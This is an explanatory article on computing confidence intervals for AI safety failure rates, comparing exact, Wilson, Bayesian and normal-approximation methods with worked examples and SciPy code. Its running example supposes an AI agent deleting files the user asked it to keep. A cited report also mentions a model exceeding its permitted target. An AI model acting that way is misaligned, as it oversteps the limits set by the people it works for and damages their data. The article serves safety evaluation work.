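# Reporting AI safety failure rates: exact confidence intervals and small, unequal cells

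## What a failure rate and its interval claim

In AI safety testing, a failure rate is the share of test attempts in which a system did the unsafe thing the testers were looking for. Developers publish these rates when they release a model, and regulators have begun to treat them as main evidence in oversight decisions, according to Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). Each rate comes from a limited number of attempts, and a second round of testing would usually give a somewhat different count. A confidence interval is a range reported with the rate to show how large that variation could be. Papers on language models have often left it out. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, criticises the field for treating a noisy estimate as a deterministic measurement. It reanalyses one public comparison of many models and finds that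 a third of the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

In an invented example, a tester gives an AI agent 20 tasks. In each task the agent could delete files that the user asked it to leave alone, and it does so in 2 of them. Each scored attempt, meaning one run of the system on one prompt or task, is a trial. A trial in which the agent deletes the files is a failure. "Failure" refers only to safety, so an agent that botches the task harmlessly has not failed. A grader, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, decides which trials were failures. The observed failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of trials, here 2/20 or 10%.

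Testers usually compare conditions, such as two versions of a model, or one model with and without a safety instruction. They also sort prompts into categories such as fraud or self-harm. Each combination of condition and category is a cell with its own failures and trials, and the 2 in 20 could easily be one of forty cells.

The observed rate estimates a true rate, the share of trials that would fail if the tester could run the same test on fresh trials forever. Kaur argues that a harm rate is a joint property of the model, the procedure for eliciting the harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the way of sampling prompts, so changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same. For example, a stricter grader who flags borderline answers raises both the true rate and the observed rate. So if the agent's true rate is 10%, that is its rate on this kind of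 task with this grader, and an interval can't be used to infer its rate on other tasks or with other graders.

### The binomial model

What does a count of 2 in 20 reveal about the true rate? The way in is to suppose that the true rate is known and to work out how often each count would then turn up. The standard model for this is the binomial distribution. If every trial fails with probability p, the probability of exactly k failures in n trials is

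P(k failures) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The last two factors give the chance of one particular sequence with k failures and n − k safe trials. C(n, k) is the number of such sequences. For 2 failures in 20 trials, it is 20 × 19 / 2 = 190.

The simplest case to do by hand is zero failures at a true rate of 10%. Only one sequence has no failures, so the probability is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times. Repeated squaring gives 0.81, 0.656, 0.430 and then 0.185 for the sixteenth power, and 0.185 × 0.656 is 0.12. An agent that does the unsafe thing one time in ten would therefore come through a 20-trial test spotless 12% of the time, or about once in eight tests. The same formula fills in the other counts:

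| True rate | 0 failures | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 66.8% | 27.2% | 5.3% | 0.6% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 12.2% | 27.0% | 28.5% | 19.0% | 9.0% | 4.3% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.8% | 7.2% | 13.0% | 76.2% |

If the true failure rate is 10%, a test of 20 trials will show an observed rate of exactly 10% less than three times in ten. The column for 2 failures shows that this count is most likely at a true rate of 10%, but would also occur about one time in twenty at a true rate of 2% and about one time in thirty-five at 30%. With more trials, the observed rate tends to be closer to the true rate. The typical distance between them, called the standard error, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true rate and n is the number of trials. At a true rate of 10%, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points for 20 trials and 0.67 points for 2,000.

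All of this assumes that the trials are independent and share a single failure probability. Independence means that the result of one trial does not make a failure in another more or less likely.

An experimenter can sometimes design a test that satisfies both. *CORE-RL* (2026) describes a method for certifying control policies learned by trial and error. The method draws the starting state of each test episode independently and adds fresh random noise to each episode, so the number of failures in N episodes follows the binomial distribution by design. Tests of language models rarely satisfy both, because someone writes the prompts, often by rewording earlier ones, and a model that fails on one wording will probably fail on the next.

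The binomial model assumes that every trial has the same probability of failure. This can hold even when some attacks work nearly every time and others never do. If the tester draws each prompt at random from a large pool, then before the draw every trial has the same chance of failure, which is the average over the pool. The assumption is harder to defend for a test assembled from several distinct parts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that results from two different sub-tasks cannot count as draws from one distribution, and that an analyst should treat each sub-task separately. If so, a benchmark's large total size does not make the estimates for its small sub-tasks more reliable.

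### What a 95% interval means

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from a hypothesis's prediction as the one observed, if the hypothesis and every other assumption of the model were correct. For instance, if the agent's true rate were 40%, a count of 2 or fewer in 20 would occur 0.4% of the time, so the p-value for that hypothesis, counting only low results, is 0.004.

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) describes a 95% confidence interval as the set of candidate values that have a p-value above 0.05 when tested against the data. For 2 failures in 20 trials, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) method, which works directly from the binomial distribution, gives an interval of 1.2% to 31.7%.

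The 95% is the confidence level, and it describes the method used to compute the interval. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, designed them for how they perform over a long series of studies. If many testers each run a valid study and compute a 95% interval, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true rate. The share that actually do is the method's coverage. Coverage can differ from the confidence level because the method is approximate or because the data violate its assumptions. Even an exact method can't have coverage of precisely 95% at every true rate, because the number of failures is always a whole number.

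Coverage is easy to work out for the invented agent. Suppose its true failure rate is 10%, and many testers each run 20 trials and compute the exact interval. A tester who sees 5 failures gets an interval of 8.7% to 49.1%, which contains 10%, as do the intervals for all smaller counts. A tester who sees 6 or more gets an interval that starts at 11.9% or higher and misses the true rate. This happens 1.1% of the time, so the coverage is 98.9%, above the stated 95%. Testers can't tell from their own results whether their interval missed. For more complicated data, an analyst can estimate coverage by simulation, as Bowyer and colleagues did. They chose true rates, generated 80,000 artificial test results from them, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

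The agent's true rate is a fixed number, so the interval from 1.2% to 31.7% either contains it or does not. It is therefore wrong to say that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying in that interval. Greenland and colleagues also warn that a value outside the interval has not been refuted, because the limits depend on the statistical model's assumptions and on the arbitrary choice of 95%. Nor does the interval predict the next test's result. If two studies are equally precise and their estimates are normally distributed, the first study's 95% interval contains the second study's estimate only 83% of the time.

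People with statistical training make these mistakes too. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and teachers of research methods, and found misunderstandings in every group (*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*). The mistake is often harmless, but it does harm when there is strong outside knowledge. For example, no failures in 5 trials give an exact interval from 0% to 52%, but someone who also knew that the same model had failed 3 of 10,000 very similar prompts would have no good reason to take a rate of 40% seriously.

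A 95% Bayesian credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the data, which is the meaning people mistakenly give a confidence interval. To compute a credible interval, the analyst must first choose a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible rate was before the test, and the interval depends partly on that choice.

### The prompts tested and the prompts they stand for

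Suppose now that the agent always gets the same result on the same task. Two of the 20 tasks always end in deleted files and the other 18 never do. The failure rate on these 20 tasks is then exactly 10%, and a rerun would give the same 2 failures. But if the tasks are a sample from thousands of similar ones that users might set, another sample of 20 could easily include no failing tasks, or four. The interval from 1.2% to 31.7% is an estimate of the failure rate across that wider population.

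*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions. The score on each question is then the average score the model would get on that question plus random variation between answers. Repeated runs average out the random variation, but only new questions reduce the uncertainty that comes from differences in average score between questions.

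*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the two targets "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also allow for the selection of questions, and two models can differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly in the wider population. The usual formula divides the spread of results across questions by the square root of the number of questions. It suits generalized accuracy, but NIST found that it gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. In the extreme case of the repeatable agent, the correct interval for the fixed set has zero width.

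Some safety papers deliberately limit their claims to the fixed set of cases they tested. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, scores eight models on 684 safety-critical moments and gives no error bars for individual models, on the grounds that the percentages are exact measurements on that set. This is coherent as long as the claim covers only those 684 moments and the responses the models gave on that occasion. A reader who wants to know how the same agents would behave at other moments still needs an interval.

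A failure rate on a fixed set of prompts is also inexact when the system's answers vary from run to run. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran each prompt three times, observed an average failure rate of about 14.4%, and warned against treating this figure as a failure probability. The warning is reasonable, because a prompt with a 10% chance of failing has a 73% chance of showing no failures in three independent runs.

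Safety testers usually want the wider reading because a deployed model has to handle more than 20 known prompts, but that reading is harder to justify. A set of attacks that a few researchers thought up is not a random sample from any particular population. In addition to sample size, Kaur lists a separate requirement that test inputs represent those a system will meet in deployment. A confidence interval does not account for test inputs that fail to do so.

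### Where safety data strain the model

The binomial model works best with many independent trials and a true rate well away from 0 and 100%. Safety data often don't meet these conditions, partly because failure rates are low. A test of 20 trials has a 98.0% chance of showing no failures if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and a 99.8% chance if it is 1 in 10,000, so the count hardly distinguishes two systems whose risks differ tenfold. Low rates also make the textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, less reliable because it depends on a normal approximation. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, uses the Wilson interval instead because normal approximations handle small samples of such data poorly. The Wilson interval is shorter than the exact one and stays stable when the observed rate is near 0 or 100%, as it is in some of the benchmark's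 cells.

Trials are also expensive, particularly when experts must write them, and dividing a modest test into categories leaves even fewer trials in each. Bowyer and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark of around 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which hold fewer than 3 problems. In a cell with 2 trials, the only possible observed rates are 0%, 50% and 100%.

Copied and reworded prompts make a test look larger than it is. If a tester includes the same prompt five times, the five trials may provide little more information than one. The effect can be large even without exact copies. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled once the calculation accounted for the grouping.

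Cells of very different sizes raise a further difficulty, because the trials no longer share one failure probability and the overall rate depends on how many trials come from each cell. For example, with the invented cell of 2 failures in 20 trials and a second invented cell of 30 failures in 1,000, dividing all failures by all trials gives 3.1%, while averaging the two cell rates gives 6.5%.

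## Computing an exact interval and choosing between methods

*The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) introduced the method that gives an interval of 1.2% to 31.7% for 2 failures in 20 trials. Readers originally took the limits from printed charts. Software now computes them, but the calculation is simple enough to check by hand.

Other methods give different limits for the same 2 in 20, and statisticians disagree about which to use. The choice matters most in small tests of rare failures and makes little difference when there are hundreds of failures.

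### Inverting two one-sided tests

The exact 95% interval contains every candidate value for the true failure rate that the analyst cannot reject. When there are 2 failures, a candidate that is too low makes 2 or more failures unlikely, and one that is too high makes 2 or fewer unlikely. The analyst computes both probabilities for each candidate and rejects it if either is below 2.5%, half of the 5% that a 95% interval leaves over.

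| Candidate true rate | Probability of 2 or more failures in 20 | Probability of 2 or fewer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 1.7% | 99.9% | rejected as too low |
| 1.2% | 2.5% | 99.8% | lower limit |
| 2% | 6.0% | 99.3% | kept |
| 10% | 60.8% | 67.7% | kept |
| 30% | 99.2% | 3.5% | kept |
| 31.7% | 99.5% | 2.5% | upper limit |
| 33% | 99.6% | 1.9% | rejected as too high |

The lower limit is 1.235% before rounding. At that rate a test of 20 trials has no failures 78.0% of the time and one failure 19.5% of the time, which leaves 2.5% for two or more. For x failures in n trials, the lower limit L and the upper limit U are the solutions of

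P(x or more failures in n trials, if the true rate is L) = 0.025

P(x or fewer failures in n trials, if the true rate is U) = 0.025

For a 99% interval, replace 0.025 with 0.005.

This construction guarantees the interval's coverage. Suppose the true rate is 10%. The interval lies wholly above 10% only when the count is so high that the probability of getting that count or a higher one is below 2.5%. The counts that meet this condition are all those at or above some threshold, so their combined probability is also below 2.5%. The same argument applies to counts that are too low, so the probability that the interval misses the true rate is less than 5%, whatever that rate is and however few the trials.

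### The beta formula and some code

Trial and error will find the limits, but there is a quicker way. Imagine 20 random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and count each number below p as a failure. The number of failures then follows the binomial distribution with rate p, and there are 2 or more failures whenever the second-smallest number is below p. The second-smallest of 20 such numbers follows the distribution Beta(2, 19), a member of a standard family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. The lower limit is therefore the 2.5% quantile of Beta(2, 19), meaning the point with 2.5% of the distribution below it. In general,

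lower limit = 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1)

upper limit = 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x)

With no failures, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is 16.8% for 20 trials. If every trial fails, the upper limit is 100% and the lower limit is 0.025^(1/n), or 83.2% for 20 trials. In Python, with the SciPy library:

```python
from scipy.stats import beta, binomtest

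def exact_interval(x, n, level=0.95):
    tail = (1 - level) / 2
    lower = 0.0 if x == 0 else beta.ppf(tail, x, n - x + 1)
    upper = 1.0 if x == n else beta.ppf(1 - tail, x + 1, n - x)
    return lower, upper

exact_interval(2, 20)      # 0.0123, 0.3170

# The same interval, ready-made:
binomtest(2, 20).proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95, method="exact")
```

Changing the last argument to "wilson" gives the Wilson interval. Naming both arguments, as here, is safest. Bowyer and colleagues print a similar snippet with the two in reverse order, which SciPy rejects.

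### Why this is not a Bayesian interval

A Bayesian analyst who starts from a uniform prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible before the test. After x failures in n trials, the posterior distribution of the rate is Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1). For 2 failures in 20 trials, this is Beta(3, 19), and its middle 95% runs from 3.0% to 30.4%.

The formulas resemble those for the exact interval, which has caused confusion. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, describes the exact interval as essentially the uniform-prior interval without its prior information, and Bowyer and colleagues repeat the description. The algebra doesn't support this description. A uniform prior is equivalent to adding one failure and one safe trial to the data. Removing both leaves Beta(2, 18), whose middle 95% runs from 1.3% to 26.0%, well below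 the exact upper limit of 31.7%.

The exact lower limit comes from Beta(2, 19), which leaves out only the extra failure, and the upper limit comes from Beta(3, 18), which leaves out only the extra safe trial. Each limit thus corresponds to a different prior, chosen to push that limit outwards, and no single prior yields both. The beta formula therefore doesn't justify saying that the exact interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate.

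### Other intervals for 2 in 20

If r = x/n is the observed rate, the normal-approximation interval is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

For 2 failures in 20, the standard error is 6.7 points, so the interval is 10% ± 13.1 points, or −3.1% to 23.1%. A failure rate can't be negative, but the formula gives a negative lower limit for 1, 2 or 3 failures in 20. With no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval is a single point at 0%. On a benchmark of 20 tool-use questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that some normal-approximation intervals for real models extended outside the possible range and others had no width.

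The Wilson interval also relies on a normal approximation, but it tests each candidate p with the standard error that p itself implies. It keeps p if the observed rate is within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of it. Candidates near zero have small standard errors and candidates nearer 50% have larger ones, so the interval reaches further up than down. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4), with z = 1.96

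For 2 failures in 20 trials, the centre is 3.92/23.84 = 16.4% and the half-width is 13.7 points, so the interval runs from 2.8% to 30.1%. The centre is higher than the observed 10% because the formula pulls it towards 50%, though less strongly as the number of trials grows.

The Jeffreys and mid-P intervals are intermediate between the exact interval and the approximate ones. The Jeffreys interval is a Bayesian interval with a Beta(½, ½) prior, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100% than a uniform prior does. Its limits are quantiles of Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½). The mid-P interval uses the same two tests as the exact interval but counts only half the probability of the observed count, which makes candidate rates easier to reject.

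| Method | Calculation for 2 in 20 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | quantiles of Beta(2, 19) and Beta(3, 18) | 1.2% to 31.7% |
| Wilson | 16.4% ± 13.7 points | 2.8% to 30.1% |
| Normal approximation | 10% ± 13.1 points | −3.1% to 23.1% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | quantiles of Beta(3, 19) | 3.0% to 30.4% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | quantiles of Beta(2.5, 18.5) | 2.1% to 28.4% |
| Mid-P | exact tests with half weight on a count of 2 | 1.7% to 29.3% |

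Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, give a shortcut for mid-P limits that averages two beta quantiles. Thulin points out that it rests on an algebraic mistake. For 2 failures in 20, the shortcut gives an upper limit of 28.3%, which is a percentage point too low, so solving the mid-P equations numerically is better.

The Wilson interval is common in current evaluations of language models. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses it for rates of unsafe responses. In *LatentMD*, Lee and Kang (2026) use it for a benchmark of formatting errors, where all 180 outputs were faulty in some cells. For 180 out of 180, the Wilson interval is 97.9% to 100%, and the exact interval is 98.0% to 100%. The exact interval is slightly shorter here, but the difference is too small to change a reader's conclusion.

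### Coverage when failures are rare

The exact interval usually covers the true rate more often than the required 95%. In the earlier example, with a true rate of 10%, its coverage was 98.9%. The method allows up to a 2.5% probability of missing on each side, but because counts are whole numbers, the actual probability is usually below that limit. If the interval also missed at 5 failures, the probability of a high-side miss would rise from 1.1% to 4.3%, which is over the limit. On the low side, a count of zero alone has a probability of 12.2%, so the interval has to include the true rate even when there are no failures.

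A 95% exact interval allows up to a 2.5% chance of missing the true rate on each side. In a test of 20 trials, a count of zero has a probability above 2.5% whenever the true rate is below 16.8%, so the interval never falls entirely below such a rate. Its coverage is therefore at least 97.5% at these rates, which are the ones that matter to most safety tests.

The approximate methods behave very differently at low rates. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is 0.5% and many testers each run 20 trials.

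| Failures in 20 | How often | Exact | Wilson | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 0% to 16.8% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 0%, misses |
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.1% to 24.9% | 0.9% to 23.6%, misses | −4.6% to 14.6% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.2% to 31.7%, misses | 2.8% to 30.1%, misses | −3.1% to 23.1% |
| Coverage | | 99.6% | 90.5% | 9.5% |

Three or more failures occur about once in 7,500 tests, too rarely to affect the totals. The normal-approximation interval misses the true rate whenever a test finds no failures, which happens nine times in ten. This error is dangerous because the interval then implies that the agent never fails. The Wilson interval contains the true rate when a test finds no failures. It misses when the test finds one, because its lower limit of 0.9% is above the true 0.5%, so a tester who relied on it would overstate the danger.

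With 20 trials, the Wilson interval's coverage is lowest for true rates just under 0.89%, the unrounded lower limit for one failure. The interval contains such a rate only if the test is clean, which has a probability of 83.7%. With more trials, the minimum coverage barely changes but occurs at a lower true rate. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than “Exact” for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, give a minimum of 83.5% for 10 trials, at a true rate of 1.8%, and 83.8% for 100 trials, at a true rate of 0.2%. For tests of fewer than 50 trials, Brown and colleagues suggest replacing the lower limit with 0.051/n after one failure and 0.355/n after two. For 20 trials these limits are 0.3% and 1.8%, so the interval would contain the 0.5% rate after one failure.

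When failures are few, Wilson upper limits are more reliable than those from the normal approximation. If the true rate is just above 30.1%, the whole Wilson interval falls below it whenever there are 2 or fewer failures, which happens 3.5% of the time instead of the intended 2.5%. The normal approximation's upper limit is 23.1%, and if the true rate is just above that, its interval falls too low about 12% of the time.

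Bayesian intervals need a correction for rare failures. After no failures in 20 trials, the middle 95% of the uniform-prior posterior runs from 0.12% to 16.1%, because the method always cuts off the lowest 2.5% of the posterior. If the true rate is 0.1%, this interval misses it, and so does the interval for any higher count, so the coverage is zero. Brown and colleagues avoid the problem in their Jeffreys interval by setting the lower limit to 0 when there are no failures. The code that Bowyer and colleagues print does not make this change, so anyone who copies the code for a safety test should add the change.

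### The dispute over conservatism

Critics of the exact interval object to its width. Agresti and Coull argue that most practitioners understand a confidence level as average performance across many uses of a method, so the average is what a method should get right. They calculated the coverage of nominal 95% intervals averaged over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%:

| Trials | Exact | Wilson | Normal approximation |
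|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.0% | 95.5% | 64.1% |
| 15 | 98.0% | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| 30 | 97.3% | 95.2% | 87.5% |
| 50 | 96.9% | 95.2% | 90.1% |
| 100 | 96.5% | 95.1% | 92.2% |

The Wilson interval is clearly best on this measure. At 20 trials, its coverage falls below 90% for only about 1% of possible true rates.

That 1% is less reassuring for a safety test. Half of it consists of true rates between 0.5% and 0.9% and in a narrow range just under 2.8%, and the other half is the mirror image near 100%. An even average weights true rates of 0.7% and 50.7% equally, but a developer about to release a model is far more likely to face 0.7%. Agresti and Coull found similar results with an average concentrated on lower rates, but that average centred on 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, so it also gave little weight to rates under 1%.

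Brown and colleagues call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists on coverage that never falls below the stated level. For up to 40 trials, they recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval. For larger tests, they prefer the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds about two failures and two safe trials to the data and then applies the normal-approximation formula. With 2 failures in 20 trials, the adjusted rate is 4/24, and the interval runs from 1.8% to 31.6%.

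They mainly criticize the unadjusted normal approximation, and their evidence against it is decisive. At a true rate of 0.5%, its coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592. This happens because the interval for one failure in 591 trials just includes 0.5%, while the interval for one failure in 592 ends just below it. A large number of trials therefore doesn't ensure good coverage when only about three failures are expected.

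Thulin calculates that the exact interval is wider than the Wilson, Jeffreys or Agresti–Coull interval by about 1/n on average, where n is the number of trials, almost regardless of the true rate. That is about 5 percentage points for 20 trials and 0.1 points for 1,000, although the approximation is rough for small tests. An exact interval therefore needs more trials to reach the same average width. For an average width of 5 points at a true rate of 5%, it needs 329 trials, about 40 more than a Jeffreys interval. The difference stays near 40 for any true rate between 5% and 95%, so it is proportionally smaller at rates near 50%, where any method needs more than 1,500 trials.

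Several statisticians who commented on the paper by Brown and colleagues defended guaranteed coverage. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that too much coverage is a lesser fault than too little. They also pointed out that some exact intervals are shorter than Clopper–Pearson. At 25 trials, the Jeffreys interval was never more than 2.5 points shorter on average than the exact alternatives they examined. Thulin still prefers Clopper–Pearson because the shorter exact intervals have odd properties. With one of these methods, the 90% interval can extend outside the 95% interval for the same data.

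In their reply, Brown and colleagues observed that most statistical models only approximate reality, so coverage is approximate anyway. They accepted that the binomial model can be unusually accurate, and Thulin uses the same fact to defend exact methods, since there is less reason to approximate a distribution that is known. Approximate methods can also undercover even in quite large tests. With 250 trials and true rates between 1% and 99%, Thulin puts the lowest coverage at about 88% for the Jeffreys interval and 93% for the Wilson interval.

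Some recent AI safety proofs depend on this guarantee. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that may misperceive their state, estimates error rates from labelled data and uses the resulting intervals in a safety theorem. The theorem requires intervals that hold with a stated probability at every sample size and true rate. A method that achieves that probability only on average would leave a gap in the proof, so the paper uses exact intervals even though they are wider. *CORE-RL* uses them for the same reason.

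An exact interval can still be uninformative when the sample is small. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) computes 99% exact intervals for the probability that a model produces harmful output. In a setting where no harmful samples appeared, the lower limit was zero. The limits also jumped as sampling continued, as expected, because each harmful sample raises them abruptly while each safe one lowers them slightly.

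The case for exact intervals depends on whether the trials are independent and on which limit the analyst needs. If the trials are drawn independently, as in *CORE-RL*, the exact interval has its guaranteed coverage, and beyond a few dozen trials it is only slightly wider than an approximate one. If several trials share a prompt, the binomial model is wrong and even an exact interval can undercover, so calling it "exact" would claim too much. In a small test with few failures, a Wilson upper limit is nearly as trustworthy as an exact one, but its lower limit is not. An analyst who has seen one failure in 20 trials therefore needs the exact interval more for claiming a minimum failure rate than for claiming a maximum.

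### Evidence from simulated language-model tests

Bowyer and colleagues designed their 80,000 simulated datasets to resemble small language-model benchmarks. In the experiment on a single rate, they drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They measured coverage at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%.

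In the smaller datasets, normal-approximation and bootstrap intervals covered the true rate far less often than stated. The bootstrap intervals came from resampling the observed data 10,000 times. Other methods achieved the same coverage as these two with shorter intervals. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior stayed close to the stated coverage at every dataset size. The exact interval met its guarantee but was wider than necessary.

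*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports similar results for samples of 15 to 100 items. Average coverage was 95.3% for Wilson intervals, 95.6% for Jeffreys intervals and 82.5% for the bootstrap. At 15 items, the bootstrap's coverage was only 69.4%. The lowest coverage in any simulated setting was 90.8% for the Wilson interval and 89.0% for the Jeffreys interval. The theoretical minimum for the Wilson interval is close to 84%, so the simulations probably did not include a true rate in the narrow range where its coverage is lowest.

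The same reservation applies more strongly to Bowyer and colleagues. Their simulation drew true rates evenly from 0 to 100%, so only about one of the 100 would be below 1%, and half would be above 50%. That spread suits a benchmark of ability better than a test for rare unsafe behaviour. The design also favours the Bayesian method, because the true rates came from the same prior that the method assumes, which guarantees correct coverage on average.

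To check how much the match mattered, the researchers repeated the experiment with true rates clustered around 50%, 83% and 17% while the analysis kept its uniform prior. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small samples, but this problem faded quickly as the samples grew. The researchers also tested true rates fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%. By symmetry, a rate of 95% is as extreme as a failure rate of 5%, so none of these checks covers the failure rates below 1% that many safety tests aim to measure.

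Their other experiments cover more than a single rate from independent items. In one, they divided datasets of 10, 30, 100 and 300 items into groups of five and let the success rate vary between groups, as it might between reading passages. Methods that ignored the groups had lower coverage than stated. So did the adjusted standard error that Miller recommends for grouped questions, when there were few groups. Only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the groups had the right coverage at every size. This model too had the advantage of matching the process that generated the data, but the researchers knew of no ready-made non-Bayesian alternative for such small datasets.

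The next experiment compared two independently tested models by the difference between their success rates and by their odds ratio. The normal-approximation interval for the difference again covered the true value too rarely. Replacing 1.96 with the larger multiplier from the t distribution improved coverage, but in the smallest samples the intervals became more than 100 points wide, which made them useless. For the odds ratio, an interval based on Fisher's exact test was too conservative, and it was infinitely wide in 43.5% of comparisons with 3 items per model and in 1.9% with 100. Bayesian intervals did well on both measures.

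In the paired experiment, both models answered the same questions, and the correlation between their results varied from perfectly negative to perfectly positive. Every method except the Bayesian ones performed badly in small samples, including the normal approximation that accounted for the pairing. A Bayesian analysis that ignored the pairing did reasonably well, but the researchers prefer the paired version because it held up better when the prior was wrong.

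Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single rate and Bayesian methods for more complicated designs. They see no reason to keep the normal approximation even for large datasets, since the alternatives are as easy to compute and perform no worse. The evidence fully supports their view of the normal approximation and the bootstrap, but it doesn't settle the choice between Wilson and exact intervals for rare failures, because the simulations barely covered the rates at which the two differ most.

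### Choosing by purpose

The exact interval is the right choice when a decision depends on one of the limits. This includes claims that a failure rate is below a release threshold or above zero by some margin, and any limit used in a formal proof. The guarantee must hold for the particular system under test, and nobody knows beforehand whether its true rate lies in one of the bad ranges. If only one direction matters, a one-sided exact limit puts the whole 5% on that side.

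The Wilson interval is a good default when the intervals describe many cells and no decision depends on a single limit. It is shorter than the exact interval in most small cells and can be computed by hand. Its lower limit may be too high in cells with one or two failures, so the exact interval or the modified lower limits are safer there.

A Bayesian interval is the better choice when the analyst has relevant earlier evidence to put into the prior, or when the data have groups or pairs that the simpler formulas can't represent. The analyst should state the prior and set the lower limit to zero if the test found no failures. When failures are rare, repeating the calculation with a second prior is also worthwhile. For 2 failures in 20 trials, moving from a uniform prior to the Jeffreys prior lowers the upper limit from 30.4% to 28.4%.

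The Wilson interval can replace the normal approximation in every use, and it needs only the same inputs. Analysts should choose a method before seeing the counts and apply it to every comparable cell, because picking the shorter of two intervals cell by cell can push coverage below that of either method.

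## Reporting zero or very few failures

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in 2026, reports that the model never went beyond its permitted target in a test where an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards. If each model had 20 trials, a true failure rate of 13% for the newer one would still be plausible, but if each had 1,000, even 0.4% would be hard to reconcile with the result. Reporting only "0%" omits the number of trials, which readers need to judge how high the true failure rate could plausibly be.

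Surgeons faced the same problem when keyhole surgery became popular. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) looked at published series of operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 for a large series, or 12 in 100 for a small one.

### The upper limit after a clean test

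If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper limit U is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this limit for small clinical trials. With 20 trials, 0.05^(1/20) is 0.861, so U is 13.9%. An agent with a higher failure rate than that would have less than a 5% chance of completing 20 trials without a failure.

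Taking logarithms of the exact formula gives an approximation that needs no calculator. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and for small U the logarithm of 1 − U is close to −U, so U is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised in 1983. It always gives a slightly higher limit than the exact formula, so it is conservative. Eypasch recommends it for more than 30 cases, but even with 20 cases it gives 15%, compared with the exact limit of 13.9%.

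After a few failures, the one-sided limit comes from the same equation as the exact interval's upper limit, with 0.05 in place of 0.025. When the rate is low, dividing a fixed number by n is accurate enough:

| Failures in n trials | One-sided 95% upper limit | Top of the two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.7/n |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 5.6/n |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 7.2/n |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 8.8/n |

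One failure in 1,000 trials thus gives a one-sided limit of about 0.47%, compared with 0.30% for none.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, reports a zero properly. Its evaluator raised no false alarms on 20 components that had no real signal, and the paper compares the upper limit of 13.9% with a 20% tolerance chosen in advance. Counting the components separately in each operating regime gives 0 in 54 and a limit of 5.4%. The paper rightly treats this second result as descriptive, since results for the same component in different regimes may not be independent.

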